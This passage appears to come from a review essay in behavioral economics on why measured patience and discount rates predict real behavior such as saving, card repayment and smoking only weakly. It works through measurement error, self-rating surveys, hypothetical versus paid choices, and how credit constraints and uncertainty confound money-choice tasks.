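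The pilot study had suggested the opposite. The two mixed versions best predicted about 20 of the 27 behaviors, although none of the overall differences between versions was statistically significant. Mansell and colleagues calculated that they needed 1,573 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 between two correlations. The earlier comparison of matching and choices had only about 90 people in each group, so by the same calculation it could reliably detect a difference for a single behavior only if that difference was at least about 0.4. Without the larger pilot, that comparison would be weak evidence against matching.

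### Asking people to rate themselves

In *The Preference Survey Module* (2023), Armin Falk and colleagues argue for using short survey questions to ask people how patient they are. Paid experiments are hard to run in large surveys, whereas almost anyone can answer a question in everyday language. If the answers predict what people choose when money is at stake, researchers could use the questions in place of experiments.

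Falk and colleagues chose their survey questions by testing which ones best predicted paid choices, a procedure called experimental validation that Chapman, Ortoleva and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reassessing Qualitative Self-Assessments and Experimental Validation*. A group of 409 students in Bonn made paid choices and answered a large set of survey questions about the same preferences, with a week between the two. Falk and colleagues used a version of the chosen questions in the Global Preference Survey, their study of 76 countries. That survey's measure of patience also includes hypothetical money choices, so it is only partly a self-rating.

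Chapman and colleagues tested self-ratings of six traits, including impatience, willingness to take risks and trust, in data from about 13,000 people. For impatience, people rated from 0 to 10 how much they tend to postpone things even when it would be better not to. In two representative American samples with 4,950 people, the correlation between this rating and impatience in paid choices was zero. After correcting for random error in one of the samples, it was −0.03. In Falk and colleagues' own data it was 0.08, which is not statistically significant.

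The statement about postponing things appears in the Global Preference Survey's documents, but Chapman and colleagues note that neither of Falk and colleagues' two main published papers mentions it. The zero correlation is therefore strong evidence against using that statement as a substitute for paid choices, but it doesn't show that the survey's combined measure of patience fails.

The broader criticism is of experimental validation itself, because two measures can be closely related and still have different relationships with a third. If a self-rating correlates at 0.9 with paid choices, and paid choices correlate at 0.22 with income, the self-rating could correlate with income at anything from about −0.22 to 0.62, so even a very successful validation does not establish whether that correlation is positive or negative. Chapman and colleagues found correlations far below 0.9, the highest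 being 0.32, for altruism.

Chapman and colleagues also checked whether self-ratings are related to age, sex and education for the same reasons that paid choices are. Men, for example, rated themselves 0.34 standard deviations more willing to take risks than women did. Among men and women who made the same paid choices, the gap was still 0.35, though it should have disappeared if the ratings were just a noisy version of those choices. They found similar patterns for the other traits, including impatience. A state's rank on the self-ratings also had little relation to its rank on the paid choices, which is worrying for surveys that use self-ratings to compare places.

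The ratings were not clearly easier to answer, either. Many people chose 0, 5 or 10, especially those with lower scores on a test of cognitive ability. This tendency could create a correlation between self-ratings and income that has nothing to do with patience.

Supporters of self-ratings could reply that Chapman and colleagues treat paid choices as the standard, though these predict behavior weakly themselves. A rating can help predict behavior even if it doesn't agree with paid choices. In the study by Bartels and colleagues, a questionnaire on impulsiveness ranked above patience as a predictor. Chapman and colleagues also found that self-ratings correlate with many reported behaviors, and they accept that the ratings may contain useful information. They object to treating the ratings as measures of the preferences in economic models.

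That objection seems right for the statement about postponing things. The statement describes a habit, and people who pay late know that they put things off, so it may predict late bills quite well. But that correlation would be weak evidence about whether discounting causes late payment. The truck driver study can't show whether a direct question about patience would predict better than money choices, because its survey scale didn't include such a question.

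### Real and hypothetical money

Economists usually prefer to pay participants for their choices because they expect people to answer more carefully when money is at stake. Paying everyone is expensive, so many researchers pay only some participants. Burks and colleagues drew two people from each group of 18 to 30 and paid them for one randomly chosen decision.

Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Experimental Economics* that paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same, based on laboratory, field and online evidence. Chapman and colleagues cite their paper when discussing whether payment is essential. They hope that hypothetical choices can replace paid ones where payment is impractical, but they want more research first.

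Payment could affect how well answers predict behavior without changing the average answer, so comparing averages would miss the effect. Suppose paid choices correlate at 0.20 with saving. If a quarter of people answer at random when the money is hypothetical, and their answers have the same average and spread as everyone else's, the correlation falls to 0.15.

In the study by Mansell and colleagues, people made more than three extra patient choices when the money was a loss, but the losses-only test predicted most behaviors about as well as the standard one.

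There is little evidence across studies that paying people for their choices makes a large difference to how well discount rates predict behavior. The trainee truckers and the Danish teenagers could win real money, and their discount rates had correlations of around 0.1 with their recorded behavior. Bartels and colleagues and Mansell and colleagues found correlations of about the same size using hypothetical choices. In the 2019 review of obesity research, though, real rewards were one of the methods associated with more positive links. These studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of payment. A direct test would randomly assign people to paid or hypothetical choices and compare how well each predicts the same records. It would need about 1,600 people in each group to detect a difference of 0.1 between the correlations.

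## How much of the weakness is measurement error

People who answer the same money questions twice, a few months apart, often get different scores. They may guess, misread an offer or find the choice hard, or they may have become more or less patient. Their reports of their own behavior vary too. This random variation makes correlations smaller, which statisticians call attenuation, so patience and behavior are probably more closely related than the published correlations suggest. Researchers can estimate roughly how much more closely by measuring the same people twice.

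### How noise shrinks a correlation

Suppose a person's score X is her true patience P plus a random error, and her reported behavior Y is her true behavior B plus another random error. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that comes from true differences between people.

If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true values, X and Y move together exactly as much as P and B do. In statistical terms, the two pairs have the same covariance. But the errors spread the scores out. When the reliability of X is 0.70, the standard deviation (sd) of true patience is only √0.70, or 84%, of the standard deviation of the scores. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations:

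r observed = cov(P, B)/(sd of X × sd of Y)

r true = cov(P, B)/(sd of P × sd of B)

The sd of P is the sd of X times the square root of X's reliability, and the same goes for B and Y. Therefore:

r observed = r true × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Charles Spearman published a correction for measurement error in 1904. To estimate the true correlation between two measures, researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the measures' reliabilities. They usually use a measure's retest correlation as its reliability, because if the errors on two occasions are independent, only true differences between people can make the two scores correlate.

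### Paying the card and taking exercise

Because Bartels and colleagues surveyed everyone twice, they could estimate the reliability of every measure. It was 0.70 for their 12 money choices and 0.86 for paying the credit card in full. The correlation between the two was 0.31:

√(0.70 × 0.86) ≈ 0.776

0.31/0.776 ≈ 0.40

They print 0.39, presumably because they used unrounded figures. Either number is probably a little too high, because the 0.31 comes from two-survey averages, whereas 0.70 and 0.86 are the reliabilities of a single survey. The correlations from single surveys were 0.27 to 0.29, and dividing the middle of that range by 0.776 gives about 0.36. The average of two equally noisy scores has a reliability of 2r/(1 + r), where r is the retest correlation. That works out at 0.82 for patience and 0.92 for paying the card, and correcting 0.31 with those figures also gives about 0.36.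 (These are calculations from the published table, not results that the researchers report.)

If both measures were free of error, patience would account for about 13% of the variance in paying off the card. For the typical behavior, correcting for measurement error raises the correlation only from 0.07 to the published 0.10, or to about 0.08 if the correction uses the reliabilities of two-survey averages.

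The correction can't turn a correlation near zero into a strong one, and exercise is the clearest example. Reported exercise had a reliability of 0.71, so even a perfect relationship with patience would have appeared in a single survey as a correlation of about 0.70. The observed correlation was −0.01, and dividing it by 0.70 still gives about −0.01. Allowing for sampling error changes little, because the 95% confidence interval for the observed correlation runs from about −0.06 to 0.04, and correcting both ends widens it only to about −0.08 to 0.05.

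Measurement error could explain most of the weakness only if the patience score were very unreliable. The median reliability of the 36 behaviors was about 0.76. Using that value in the formula, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as 0.07 only if the patience score had a reliability of about 0.07, a tenth of what Bartels and colleagues found.

Measurement error may have lowered patience by a place or two in the ranking of 16 predictors, since only the question about risk was less reliable. Extraversion, which ranked higher, had a reliability of 0.90. Making the patience score that reliable would raise its correlations by at most 13%. A perfectly reliable score would raise them by about 20%, so a longer or more careful set of money questions would not help much.

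The corrected correlations are no use to a lender anyway, who has only the noisy score to work with.

### Using one measurement to correct another

Economists often want more than a correlation. They may want to know how much saving rises with each point of patience, or whether patience still matters after they account for other characteristics. In *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2015) developed a method for answering such questions using two measurements of the same trait. They applied it to repeated surveys of almost all undergraduates at the California Institute of Technology. Their examples concern risk and competition, but the method works the same way for patience.

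Suppose patience scores have a variance of 100, of which 70 comes from true differences and 30 from error. People save $10 more a month for each extra point of true patience. An ordinary regression of saving on the score would give a slope of only $7, because part of the difference between any two people's scores is error and has nothing to do with their saving. The method recovers the $10 as follows:

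1. Use each person's second score to predict the first. Someone who scores 10 points above average the second time will score only 7 points above average the first time, because on average 3 of the 10 points were luck.
2. Compare saving with the predicted scores. People who scored 10 points above average the second time save $70 more than average, and their predicted scores are 7 points above average. Dividing $70 by 7 gives $10 a point.
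3. Swap the two scores, so that the first predicts the second, and estimate both versions together. This uses all the data, and the standard errors have to allow for each person appearing twice.
4. If there are also two measurements of saving, include both. Then rescale the slope by the spread of true patience and true saving to get a correlation.

This is an instrumental-variable method, which uses one variable (the instrument) to isolate the reliable part of another. Gillen and colleagues call it "obviously related instrumental variables" because the instrument is a second measurement of the same thing. For a plain correlation, it gives about the same answer as Spearman's formula, but it also produces suitable standard errors and extends to equations with several variables. Bartels and colleagues used both this method and the simpler correction, and concluded that measurement error makes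 little difference to which behaviors patience predicts best.

Both corrections assume that the errors in the two measurements are independent. If someone misunderstands the delays in the same way both times, the mistake looks like a lasting trait, and the correction will be too small. The measures of patience and behavior can also share errors, as when people exaggerate both their patience and their prudence. The observed correlation is then too high, and the correction raises it further.

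The corrected estimates are also less precise. Perez, Hollard and Vranceanu (2021), in *How Serious is the Measurement-Error Problem in Risk-Aversion Tasks?*, simulated experiments with as much measurement error as they found in risk-aversion tasks. The instrumental-variable method removed almost all of the attenuation, but with 100 or 200 participants a real effect could still easily fail to reach statistical significance. Samples of 500 mostly solved this problem. Many laboratory studies of discounting are smaller than that, so measuring everyone twice would help them less than recruiting more people.

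### Noise in the other variables

Error in the patience score makes patience look less important than it is, but error in the variables researchers control for can make it look more important than it is.

Gillen and colleagues simulated data in which attitude to risk affects both gambling and dangerous sports, but gambling has no effect on dangerous sports. If a researcher controls for a perfect measure of risk attitude, the coefficient on gambling is zero, as it should be. The coefficient rises to 0.16 if error makes up 30% of the measure's variance, and to 0.26 if error makes up half. Increasing the sample from 100 people to 1,000 leaves these false effects the same size but makes them look more certain. In their own data, they estimate that error made up 30% to 40% of the variance of the risk measures.

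The same thing can happen with patience. Suppose cautious people save more and tend to be more patient, but patience itself has no effect on saving. If caution correlates at 0.50 with saving and 0.30 with patience, then patience will correlate at 0.15 with saving. Controlling for true caution would reduce this to zero. But the risk question that Bartels and colleagues used had a reliability of only 0.37. Controlling for a measure that noisy would leave patience with a standardized coefficient of about 0.10, or two-thirds of the false effect. Averaging two surveys, as they did, would still leave about 0.07. With a measure as reliable as their numeracy test (0.81), the coefficient from one survey would be only 0.03.

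These figures matter because the real coefficients are small, with a median of 0.06 for patience when 15 other variables are held constant. Imperfect controls could therefore account for some of the remaining links. Error in the patience score instead weakens the measured links, and it is hard to tell which effect is larger. A claim that patience predicts a behavior "controlling for risk aversion" deserves little weight when the control is one question that people answer differently a few months later.

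To deal with measurement error in controls, Gillen and colleagues recommend measuring each one in several ways and including all the measures, or a few combinations of them. A well-known earlier experiment had concluded that women are less willing than men to compete, even after accounting for overconfidence and attitudes to risk. When Gillen and colleagues controlled for several measures of both, the effect of gender on competing was no longer statistically significant.

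### The same people a year later

The reliability of 0.70 comes from one task and a gap of 4.5 months. Other tasks, and longer gaps, have given lower figures.

Meier and Sprenger measured patience at a Boston center that helps people with low and moderate incomes file their taxes. In 2007 and again in 2008, visitors made 22 choices between $50 later and a smaller sum sooner, and one person in ten received one of their choices. The researchers had 1,446 usable sets of answers over the two years, but only 203 people gave usable answers in both years.

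In each year, about 55% of participants preferred $35 today to $50 in a month, but individuals' answers were much less stable. They made the same choice in both years 73% of the time, while unrelated answers would have matched about half the time. On a given list of choices, 43% switched from the sooner to the later payment at exactly the same point in both years.

The table compares their results with those from Bartels and colleagues and from *Designing and Validating a Novel Method for Assessing Delay Discounting*. The last column shows what an observed correlation of 0.10 would become after correcting for error in the patience score alone.

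| Measure of patience | People | Time between tests | Retest correlation | Corrected value of an observed 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count of patient choices out of 12 | 1,308 | 4.5 months | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| β or δ from an adaptive task | 1,308 | 4.5 months | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| How long a person would wait for $100 | 97 | About 6 months | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| Short Monetary Choice Questionnaire | 97 | About 6 months | 0.51 | 0.14 |
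| Sum today that a person would take instead of $100 later | 97 | About 6 months | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Switching points | 203 | 1 year | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| β from the switching points | 203 | 1 year | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| δ from the switching points | 203 | 1 year | 0.25 | 0.20 |

β (present bias) and δ (steady discounting) were especially unstable in the tax center study. Meier and Sprenger calculated each of them by comparing a person's switching points on three lists, so errors on all three lists affected the result. A weak link with a β or δ calculated this way is therefore harder to interpret than a weak link with a simple count of patient choices.

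Even so, none of these corrections turns a small correlation into a large one. The Danish teenagers' patience had a correlation of 0.08 with the length of the program they applied for. Program length came from official records, so nearly all the error must be in the patience score. If that score were as unstable as the switching points in Boston, the corrected correlation would be only about 0.12.

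### Does patience itself change?

A low retest correlation may mean that the test is noisy or that people have changed. Bartels and colleagues point out that neither Spearman's formula nor the instrumental-variable method can distinguish between these explanations.

If patience really changes, changes in people's circumstances might explain it. Meier and Sprenger checked this with tax records. Of the 203 people they followed, 27% had incomes that rose by at least 30%, and 17% had incomes that fell by at least that much. Changes in income, employment, tax refunds and number of dependents hardly helped to explain who became more or less patient. Together with age, sex, education and other characteristics, they accounted for between 3% and 8% of the variation in how people's patience changed.

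The researchers also simulated people whose preferences never change but who sometimes choose the wrong option. With about as much error as other studies had found, the simulated choices correlated at 0.45 between the two years, close to the 0.46 for the real ones, so random mistakes could explain all of the instability. But more than 99% of the simulated people contradicted themselves within a list, compared with 14% of the real participants. Real people seem to settle on a cutoff and apply it consistently, then settle on a different one a year later. The change in cutoff could still be noise, but it doesn't come from separate mistakes on individual choices.

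Retesting people within the same session leaves little time for real change. Perez and colleagues collected 16 sets of such data for four tasks that measure attitudes to risk, and found that error accounted for about half the variance in each. The money choices in the Bartels study appear less noisy, since random error and 4.5 months of real change together made up only 30% of the variance.

Giving two instruments on two occasions is another way to separate noise from change. A real change in patience should affect both scores, while a slip on one instrument should not affect the other. The 97 adults in the table took both the short Monetary Choice Questionnaire and the questions about how long they would wait. The two instruments correlated at 0.74 on average when people took them on the same occasion, and at 0.55 when the scores came from different occasions. Noise should weaken both figures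 equally, so dividing the second by the first gives an estimate of how stable true patience was over six months:

0.55/0.74 ≈ 0.74

The questionnaire's retest correlation was 0.51. Dividing that by 0.74 gives a reliability of about 0.69 on a single day. By this calculation, about 31% of the variance in the scores was noise, and real change accounts for the rest of the drop to 0.51. The estimate is rough because the two correlations across occasions, which should have been about equal, were 0.45 and 0.65. A bad mood might also have affected both instruments on the same day, and this calculation would count that as a real change in patience.

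The best way to detect real change is to measure people many times, because random errors have no direction but a real change may. Wiegand's doctoral dissertation, *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time* (2026), includes such a study, which he carried out with Michael Kuhn and Steven Holloway. They surveyed students at the University of Oregon seven times over 12 weeks. The students chose between tickets for an earlier $300 prize drawing and more tickets for a later drawing. Of the 153 who began, 79 completed every survey.

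On average, these 79 students became less patient. In the first survey, a ticket for a drawing two weeks away was worth about 97% as much to them as a ticket for an immediate drawing, and by the last survey it was worth about 94%. But 35% of the students became significantly less patient and 19% significantly more patient, when chance alone should have produced about 2.5% in each direction. These differences matter because a change of the same size in everyone would have preserved the students' ranking and not weakened correlations with behavior. The tests may exaggerate the number of real changes if a student's answers within one survey share an error, for example because he was rushing. The repeated questions may also have caused some of the average decline in patience, as Wiegand acknowledges, and the study ran through final exams.

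Some students in the study planned to wait for a later drawing but chose the earlier one when its date came. Researchers usually interpret such a reversal as present bias, but it also happens when a person has become less patient in the meantime. Wiegand attributes 72% of the inconsistency between students' advance choices and their later ones to changes in patience over time.

Whether real changes in patience weaken predictions depends on whether behavior changes too. If people who become less patient also start leaving card balances unpaid, patience should predict payment better when both are measured in the same survey than when they are measured in different ones. But Bartels and colleagues found that it predicted payment about equally well in both cases. A temporary change in patience therefore seems no more useful than random error for predicting an established habit like card payment.

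## What money choices measure besides patience

A patience score reflects more than patience and random error. A person's debts, savings, skill with numbers and trust in the researcher can all affect whether she takes $55 today or waits for $75. Many of these influences change slowly, so they raise the score's retest correlation, and the usual corrections for noise leave them in the estimate of her patience.

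In their review *Measuring Time Preferences*, Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2020) explain that choices about money depend partly on things other than time preference. In most economic models, patience concerns consumption, such as a choice between a meal now and a better meal later. Researchers offer money because it is easier to hand out, and they often assume that people spend each payment on the day it arrives. Cohen and colleagues object that people would do this only if they had no way to move money between dates or did not think about the future at all.

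### A borrower at 20% and a saver at 3%

Suppose a researcher offers two people $100 today or $110 in a year. One owes money on a credit card at 20% a year, and the other has savings that earn 3%.

The borrower should take the $100 and pay down her card, because in a year she will owe $120 less, which is better than receiving $110. The saver should wait. If he wants to spend $100 today, he can withdraw it from his savings. In a year he will have $103 less in savings, but he will receive the $110.

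Neither answer depends on patience. Even a very impatient saver does better by waiting for the $110 and spending his savings in the meantime, and even a very patient borrower does better by taking the earlier payment and paying down her card. From a full list of such choices, a researcher would estimate a discount rate of 20% for the borrower and 3% for the saver, which are just the interest rates on her card and his savings.

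Patience affects how much people spend, but it may not show up in their choices between money now and money later. Dean and Sautmann (2020) show why with a small example in *Credit Constraints and the Measurement of Time Preferences*. Two people each earn 3 units this year and 3 next year, and can borrow or save at zero interest. An extra unit is worth 1/c to someone who already consumes c.

- The patient person values both years equally and consumes 3 in each. An extra unit is worth 1/3 to her in either year.
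- The impatient person gives next year half as much weight, so he borrows 1 and consumes 4 this year and 2 next year. An extra unit is worth 1/4 this year and 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 next year.

The impatient person gives the same answers as the patient one because he has already borrowed, which leaves both of them indifferent between a unit now and a unit next year.

Patience matters more for someone with no debt and no savings who could borrow at 20% or save at 3%. She should always wait for a return above 20% and never for one below 3%. Between those rates, her choice depends on how much she wants to spend the money now.

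Most people don't answer the way this argument implies. On the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, anyone who can borrow at 20% should choose the later payment on 21 of the 27 items, which gives a k of about 0.0006. The median in the samples of Chabris and colleagues was about ten times that. Perhaps many people can't borrow at such rates, or they answer without thinking about their debts and savings, a habit economists call narrow bracketing. A narrow bracketer's answers may still reflect her patience, while those of someone short of cash partly reflect the shortage.

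### Good and bad weeks in Mali

Dean and Sautmann tested these possibilities with 1,013 poor households in Bamako, Mali. In each of three consecutive weeks, the head of the household chose between 300 CFA francs (about $0.60) a week later and amounts from 50 to 400 francs that day. Surveyors also recorded the household's income, spending and emergencies, such as illness, theft or damage to the house.

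The answers should respond to these events differently depending on how a household handles money:

| Household | Extra income | Emergency | More savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its finances when answering | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Borrows and saves freely at one rate | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Cannot borrow or save | More patient answers | Less patient answers | No effect |
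| Can borrow, but at a rising cost | More patient answers | Less patient answers | More patient answers |

The results matched the last row. On average, household heads answered as if money today were worth 4.7 times as much as money in a week. An extra $100 from sources they had little control over, such as rent or the repayment of a loan, lowered that ratio by about 0.41. An emergency raised it by nearly 0.3, and households that added to their savings gave more patient answers.

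Dean and Sautmann compared each household with itself in other weeks, so lasting differences in patience can't explain these results. Temporary changes in patience might, if they led people both to take money today and to earn less. But then the link should be strongest for income that people can control, such as wages, and wages had no clear effect.

Still, these effects are modest. A hundred dollars, more than three weeks' income for the median household, changed the ratio by only 0.28 standard deviations. Answers also correlated at about 0.7 from one week to the next. This stability could come from patience or from some households always being short of cash, and comparing each household with itself can't separate the two.

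Dean and Sautmann count five other studies that found a link between people's finances and their money choices, and three that found none, including the tax center study by Meier and Sprenger. A study can find no link even if people do consider their finances, because someone who can borrow easily has no reason to change her answers after a bad week.

### A cash transfer in Nairobi

In *Intertemporal choice bracketing and the measurement of time preferences*, Alem, Loeser and Mahajan (2024) tested whether people take their finances into account. They recruited 349 people from a Nairobi neighborhood, mostly informal workers, and gave 150 of them, chosen at random, 8,000 Kenyan shillings (about $80), or roughly three months' income. Over the next six weeks, everyone repeatedly chose between 200 shillings today and 180 to 600 shillings later.

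People who did not get the transfer chose the later payment 33% of the time, and the transfer raised this by 9.5 percentage points. The transfer was assigned at random, which can't make anyone more patient, so having cash probably made waiting easier. At least some people therefore took their other money into account when choosing, rather than bracketing narrowly.

The researchers also offered everyone a savings account that paid out only at the end of the study, in week 10. For some, it paid 20% a month, so 200 shillings deposited in week 6 became 240 in week 10. In the week 6 survey, the same person could choose between 200 shillings that day and 240 in week 10. The same laboratory paid out both through the same mobile money service, so a person who considered all her finances together should have made the same decision both times.

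Many people did not choose as the borrowing-and-lending argument predicts. In periods when they made a deposit, they still chose 200 shillings today over 600 later about 33% of the time, although no account paid more than 20% a month. In periods when they made no deposit, they chose 180 shillings later over 200 today about 16% of the time, although they could have taken the 200 and kept it. Excluding people who misremembered their interest rate hardly changed these figures. People seem to take their finances into account, but not as systematically as the argument requires.

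Alem and colleagues then divided the sample by income. The transfer raised the share of patient choices by 16 points among people with above-median income, but by only 4 points among poorer people, which is not clearly different from zero. Money choices predicted saving only in the poorer group. A poorer person who always waited was about 17 points more likely to make a deposit in a given period than one who never waited, while in the richer group the difference was about 2 points. Alem and colleagues conclude that money choices predict saving mainly because some people bracket narrowly and their answers reveal how patient they are.

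This would be good news for researchers who use money choices to measure patience, but the evidence is thin. The estimate of 4 points has a confidence interval from about −5 to 13, so the transfer may have affected poorer people as much as it did the average participant. Nor was there a statistically significant difference between the groups in how well choices predicted saving. Alem and colleagues did find a similar income pattern in other researchers' data on 1,060 American workers, surveyed just before or just after payday. In that sample, payday barely changed the average share of money people chose to receive later.

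### When the second $100 is worth less than the first

Estimated discount rates are also too high if researchers treat every dollar as equally valuable, because most people value each extra dollar less than the last. In *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences*, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2008) estimated this decline from Danish adults' attitudes to risk and allowed for it when estimating their discount rates. The resulting rates were significantly lower than those in previous studies.

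Laury, McInnes and colleagues (2012), in *Avoiding the Curves*, give the average rate from the Danish study as 10.1% a year. Their own participants had an average annual rate of 55.5% assuming that every dollar counts equally, but 14.1% with a correction like that of Andersen and colleagues. At the first rate, $100 in a year is worth about $64 now, and at the second, about $88.

They also tried a method that avoids the problem. Participants chose between a 50% chance of $200 in three weeks and a slightly better chance of $200 in twelve weeks. Because the prize is the same on both dates, how much a participant values the second $100 doesn't affect the choice. A person who is indifferent between a 50% chance in three weeks and a 52.7% chance in twelve has a nine-week discount factor of 50/52.7, equivalent to a discount rate of about 35% a year. The average rate by this method was 12.2%.

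The agreement between the two methods is encouraging, but other studies that allowed for the declining value of each extra dollar have produced very different discount rates. Laury and colleagues cite estimates of 30%, 51.3% and 726%. Andreoni and colleagues also found that corrections based on gambles predicted poorly.

For predicting behavior, the average rate at which extra money loses value matters less than whether that rate differs between people. Someone for whom extra money loses value quickly will look impatient and also tends to avoid risk. If she saves a lot for emergencies, her caution will weaken the correlation between patient answers and saving.

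### Doubting that the money will arrive

People may also take the earlier payment because they don't trust the researcher to deliver the later one. Suppose a perfectly patient person thinks there is a 90% chance that $100 promised in 30 days will arrive. On average the promise is worth $90, so she would accept anything above $90 today. The researcher would calculate:

k = (100/90 − 1)/30 ≈ 0.0037

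That is more than half of the typical k in Boston, from someone who doesn't discount at all.

Measured discounting also depends on how a participant's doubt about being paid varies with the delay. If she gives every later payment a 90% chance of arriving, however long the wait, she will seem to have present bias with a β of 0.9. If she thinks the risk of not being paid grows steadily with each week of delay, she will seem to discount at a steady rate.

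Researchers can reduce this problem by putting both payments in the future, as Laury and colleagues did, so that both are equally inconvenient and about equally doubtful. But such a task can't detect present bias. In Mali, Dean and Sautmann kept immediate payments but began with a round of choices between future payments only, so that households could see the surveyors return with the money. In Nairobi, 95% of participants said at the start that they trusted the laboratory to pay on time. The Mali and Nairobi studies still found very steep discounting, so distrust is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

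### Not knowing what the later money is worth

Many people don't know exactly how much $100 in a year is worth to them now. In *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, Enke and Graeber (2021) measured this uncertainty by asking participants, after each set of choices, how likely it was that their true valuation fell within the range their answers implied. Participants expressed some doubt about 75% to 80% of their decisions, both for hypothetical money and for restaurant delivery vouchers.

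Unsure participants treated different delays as more alike than sure participants did. In the model that Enke and Graeber use, a person's answer is a mixture of her true valuation and a default that does not depend on the delay:

answer = λ × true valuation + (1 − λ) × default

λ is 1 for someone who knows exactly what she wants, and lower for someone who is unsure. Suppose a person truly discounts by 2% a month, her default for any later payment of $100 is $50, and λ is 0.5:

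| Delay | True value of $100 | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $98 | $74 |
| 6 months | $89 | $69 |
| 1 year | $78 | $64 |
| 4 years | $38 | $44 |

She looks much too impatient about the next month and slightly too patient about the next four years. The Monetary Choice Questionnaire has no delays longer than about six months, so this kind of uncertainty would make her score too high. Random slips make some people look too patient and others too impatient, but this uncertainty would raise the score of everyone who has it.

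Enke and Graeber also made the decisions harder for some participants, by having them add numbers at the same time or by putting a math problem into the choices. Those who added numbers became more impatient over short delays and less impatient over very long ones, as the model predicts. In another test, they told participants that a panel of economists recommended the most patient option. Participants who had been unsure were twice as likely to change their answers toward it. If their first answers had simply expressed what they wanted, they would have had less reason to change them.

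Uncertainty and present bias affect choices separately. Uncertainty was unrelated to whether people became more impatient when the earlier option was available immediately, and the best model of the data had to include both.

Some people may choose without estimating a value for each option. Ericson, White and colleagues, in *Money Earlier or Later*, found that simple comparisons of amounts and delays predicted new choices better than the exponential and hyperbolic formulas did. Someone making these comparisons might notice that $75 is $20, or about 36%, more than $55 and weigh that against the wait.

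Skill with numbers therefore probably influences patience scores. In Bartels and colleagues' data, patient choices correlated at 0.21 with numeracy and 0.25 with financial literacy. People who understand interest may recognize $75 in 61 days as an excellent return on $55. Patient people may also put more effort into learning about money, in which case financial literacy is partly a result of patience.

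Financial literacy could explain all of the correlation between patience and the typical behavior, but only part of the correlation between patience and paying the credit card in full. If literacy fully explained a correlation between patience and a behavior, that correlation would equal 0.25 times the correlation between literacy and the behavior. The typical behavior correlates with patience at 0.07, so literacy would need to correlate with it at only 0.28, which is quite possible. Paying the card in full correlates with patience at 0.31, so literacy would need to correlate with it at 1.24, which is impossible because no correlation can exceed 1.

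### Hidden links and false ones

These influences could weaken or strengthen the correlation between money choices and behavior. If half of the stable variation in a score is unrelated to both patience and the behavior, a true correlation of 0.20 between the two shrinks to about 0.14.

A factor other than patience can also hide a link between the answers and behavior by pushing them in opposite directions. A shopkeeper who earns 10% a month by buying more stock should take money today unless waiting pays more than that. Her answers look impatient even though she invests all her spare money for the future. If owning such a business correlates at −0.30 with patient answers and at 0.40 with saving, it lowers the correlation between patient answers and saving by about 0.12 (0.30 × 0.40), which is more than the typical correlation in these studies.

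A shortage of cash can make impatient answers correlate with card debt even if patience has no effect on borrowing, because it leads people both to take money today and to leave their card balances unpaid. If being short of cash correlates at 0.25 with impatient answers and at 0.40 with card debt, that alone would produce a correlation of 0.10 (0.25 × 0.40) between impatient answers and card debt.

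Economists often control for income and access to credit, as Meier and Sprenger did in their study of card debt. These controls help only partly, because the answers depend on how badly a person needs money that week. Annual income and a credit limit don't show whether her car has just broken down or her employer has paid her late. In Mali, such temporary events changed the answers of people whose usual income was the same. If the controls captured half of the variation in cash shortage, about half of the false correlation of 0.10 would remain.

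Controlling for savings and credit can also remove part of the effect of patience on borrowing, because impatient people probably save less, as Dean and Sautmann suggest, and so are more often short of cash. The remaining correlation could therefore be too high or too low, and adding more financial variables doesn't show which.

### Offering work instead of money

Some researchers avoid the problem by using something people can't easily borrow or save. In *Working over Time* (2015), Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger asked participants to divide both tedious tasks and money between an earlier and a later date. Participants showed little present bias with money but significantly more with work, which they tended to put off when they had to start right away.

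Present bias in the work task also predicted who wanted a commitment device that would limit their freedom to change the work schedule later. Theory predicts this for people who know they tend to put things off. However, the commitment covered the same tasks in the same experiment, so the result provides little evidence about whether the measure would predict smoking or card debt. Work in the experiment isn't completely separate from the rest of life either. Dean and Sautmann point out that a participant can reschedule her other work to make room for it.

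Cohen and colleagues recommend moving away from money when measuring time preference. They judge the most common methods poorly suited to the task if consumption is what people care about. In almost all the studies they review, measures of time preference explain less than 5% of the differences in behavior between people. They expect better methods to raise that figure, but not by much, because complex decisions depend on much besides general patience. Better methods could even lower some correlations, such as the one with card debt, if a shortage of cash accounts for part of them.

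## Why groups of behaviors are predicted better than single ones

Even a perfect measure of patience would not explain much of why one person smokes and another doesn't, because so many other things affect smoking. Chabris and colleagues list several, including local cigarette taxes, family attitudes to smoking, a partner who smokes or hates smoke, an older sibling who could supply cigarettes, and genes that affect how nicotine acts on the brain. Most of these have little to do with whether a person flosses or saves. They argue that this is why the discount rate, k, predicts single behaviors weakly, and that it should predict the sum of many behaviors much better.

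### One behavior with many causes

In one model, a person enjoys a behavior now and it harms her later. Suppose a smoker's first cigarette of the week is worth 29 units to her, the second 28, and so on, and each one does 20 units of harm years later. If she discounts the harm by 10%, it counts as 18, and she stops after 12 cigarettes. If she discounts it by 20%, it counts as 16, and she smokes 14. If each cigarette did only 5 units of harm, the same change in patience would add one cigarette. Patience therefore affects behavior more when the delayed harm is large.

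Now suppose she moves in with a smoker, and each cigarette becomes worth 10 more to her. At the lower discount rate, she goes from 12 cigarettes to 22, a much bigger change than the one caused by the difference in discount rates.

Chabris and colleagues write the level of a behavior as a sum of its causes. With one other general trait, it looks like this:

B = aP + bG + S

B is the behavior, scored so that higher means less far-sighted. P is the discount rate, G is the other general trait, such as depression, and S combines all the causes specific to that behavior. If the causes are unrelated to each other, and P and G each have a variance of 1, patience accounts for this share of the variance:

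a²/(a² + b² + s²)

where s² is the variance of S. The full model has many general traits, each of which adds a term to the denominator.

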